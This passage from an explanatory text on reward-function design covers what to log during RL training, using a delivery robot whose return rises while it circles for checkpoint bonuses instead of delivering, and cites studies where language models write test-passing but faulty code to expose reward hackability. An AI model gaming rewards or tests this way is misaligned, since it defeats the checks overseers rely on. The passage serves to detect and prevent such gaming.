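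A check that needs no training is especially useful when a language model writes the rewards, because the model can quickly produce many candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average candidate fails, so a designer has to generate many and select the best. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the alignment score to discard candidates for a racing game in which fully training one agent takes about ten days. The preferences behind the score came mostly from a model that compared videos of earlier agents, so any mistakes it made would carry over to the filter. *PROF* (2025) instead checks whether a reward function gives an expert's episodes higher returns than other recorded episodes and than copies of the expert's episodes with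 random noise added.

### What to record during training

Average return alone can't show whether an agent is doing its task. Suppose the delivery robot trains with the draft reward, and its episodes follow the patterns in the audit.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.8 | 27.2 |
| Delivered the parcel | 60% (slowly) | 10% (quickly) |
| Crashed | 10% | 5% |
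| Ran out of time | 30% (loitering) | 85% (circling) |
| Checkpoint bonuses per episode | 2.4 | 42.9 |

The return rises fifteenfold while deliveries fall by five-sixths. A designer who records the rates of success, failure and timeout separately from the reward would notice this immediately. Recording each part of the reward separately helps find the cause, which here is the checkpoint bonus. According to Cardenoso and Caarls, Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes rewards, tracks these parts during training and uses them to revise the reward.

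Episode length should be averaged separately for each kind of ending, because a fall in the overall average may mean either faster deliveries or earlier crashes. The overall average is 70 steps if every episode ends in a delivery after 70 steps, but it is also 70 if two-thirds of episodes end in a delivery after 100 steps and the rest end in a crash after 10.

The return is still worth recording because, as with the AI wolf, comparing it with the return of a simple hand-written program helps to distinguish a bad reward from unfinished training. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight papers with shaped rewards and found that only three reported returns, which made it hard to tell why the cars crashed.

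Results should also be broken down by layout. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart, and an average over all layouts could have hidden that difference.

### Episodes that nobody thought of

The delivery audit covers only five episodes, none with pedestrians, so neither repair changes the return for pushing through a crowd. If the robot does this and arrives in 30 steps, its return is 20 + 4 − 3 = 21, higher than for the quick delivery. Looking for missing outcomes might reveal the problem, but only if someone thinks of crowds.

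Muslimani and colleagues warn that checking a reward function on a narrow set of episodes can miss faults that appear in other situations. They suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained with different rewards. In the food-and-water grid, scores based on 12 such episodes closely matched scores based on 1,200. However, far fewer unexpected situations can arise in a grid with two needs than in an office building.

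Another approach is to search for bad episodes automatically. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find answers that exploit a learned reward and a second to detect them. The second model examines the reward model's internal activity, because honest and exploitative answers can both earn a high reward.

The number of flaws a search finds in a reward function depends on the model used to search. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied programming tasks in which a model earns its reward by passing a set of tests. A language model tried to write faulty solutions that would still pass, and Rajan ran each one to see whether it behaved differently from the correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found a solution that passed but behaved differently for 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks. The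 stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8 per cent on average over three runs, and for 35 of the 49 tasks across all three runs combined. Some of these differences in behaviour may be harmless. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected a case described in the task itself on 21.8 per cent of tasks.

Fixes to a reward function need to be checked as carefully as the original. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the faulty solutions, but 61.9 per cent of those tests also rejected the correct solution. Adding them unchecked would have penalised correct solutions.
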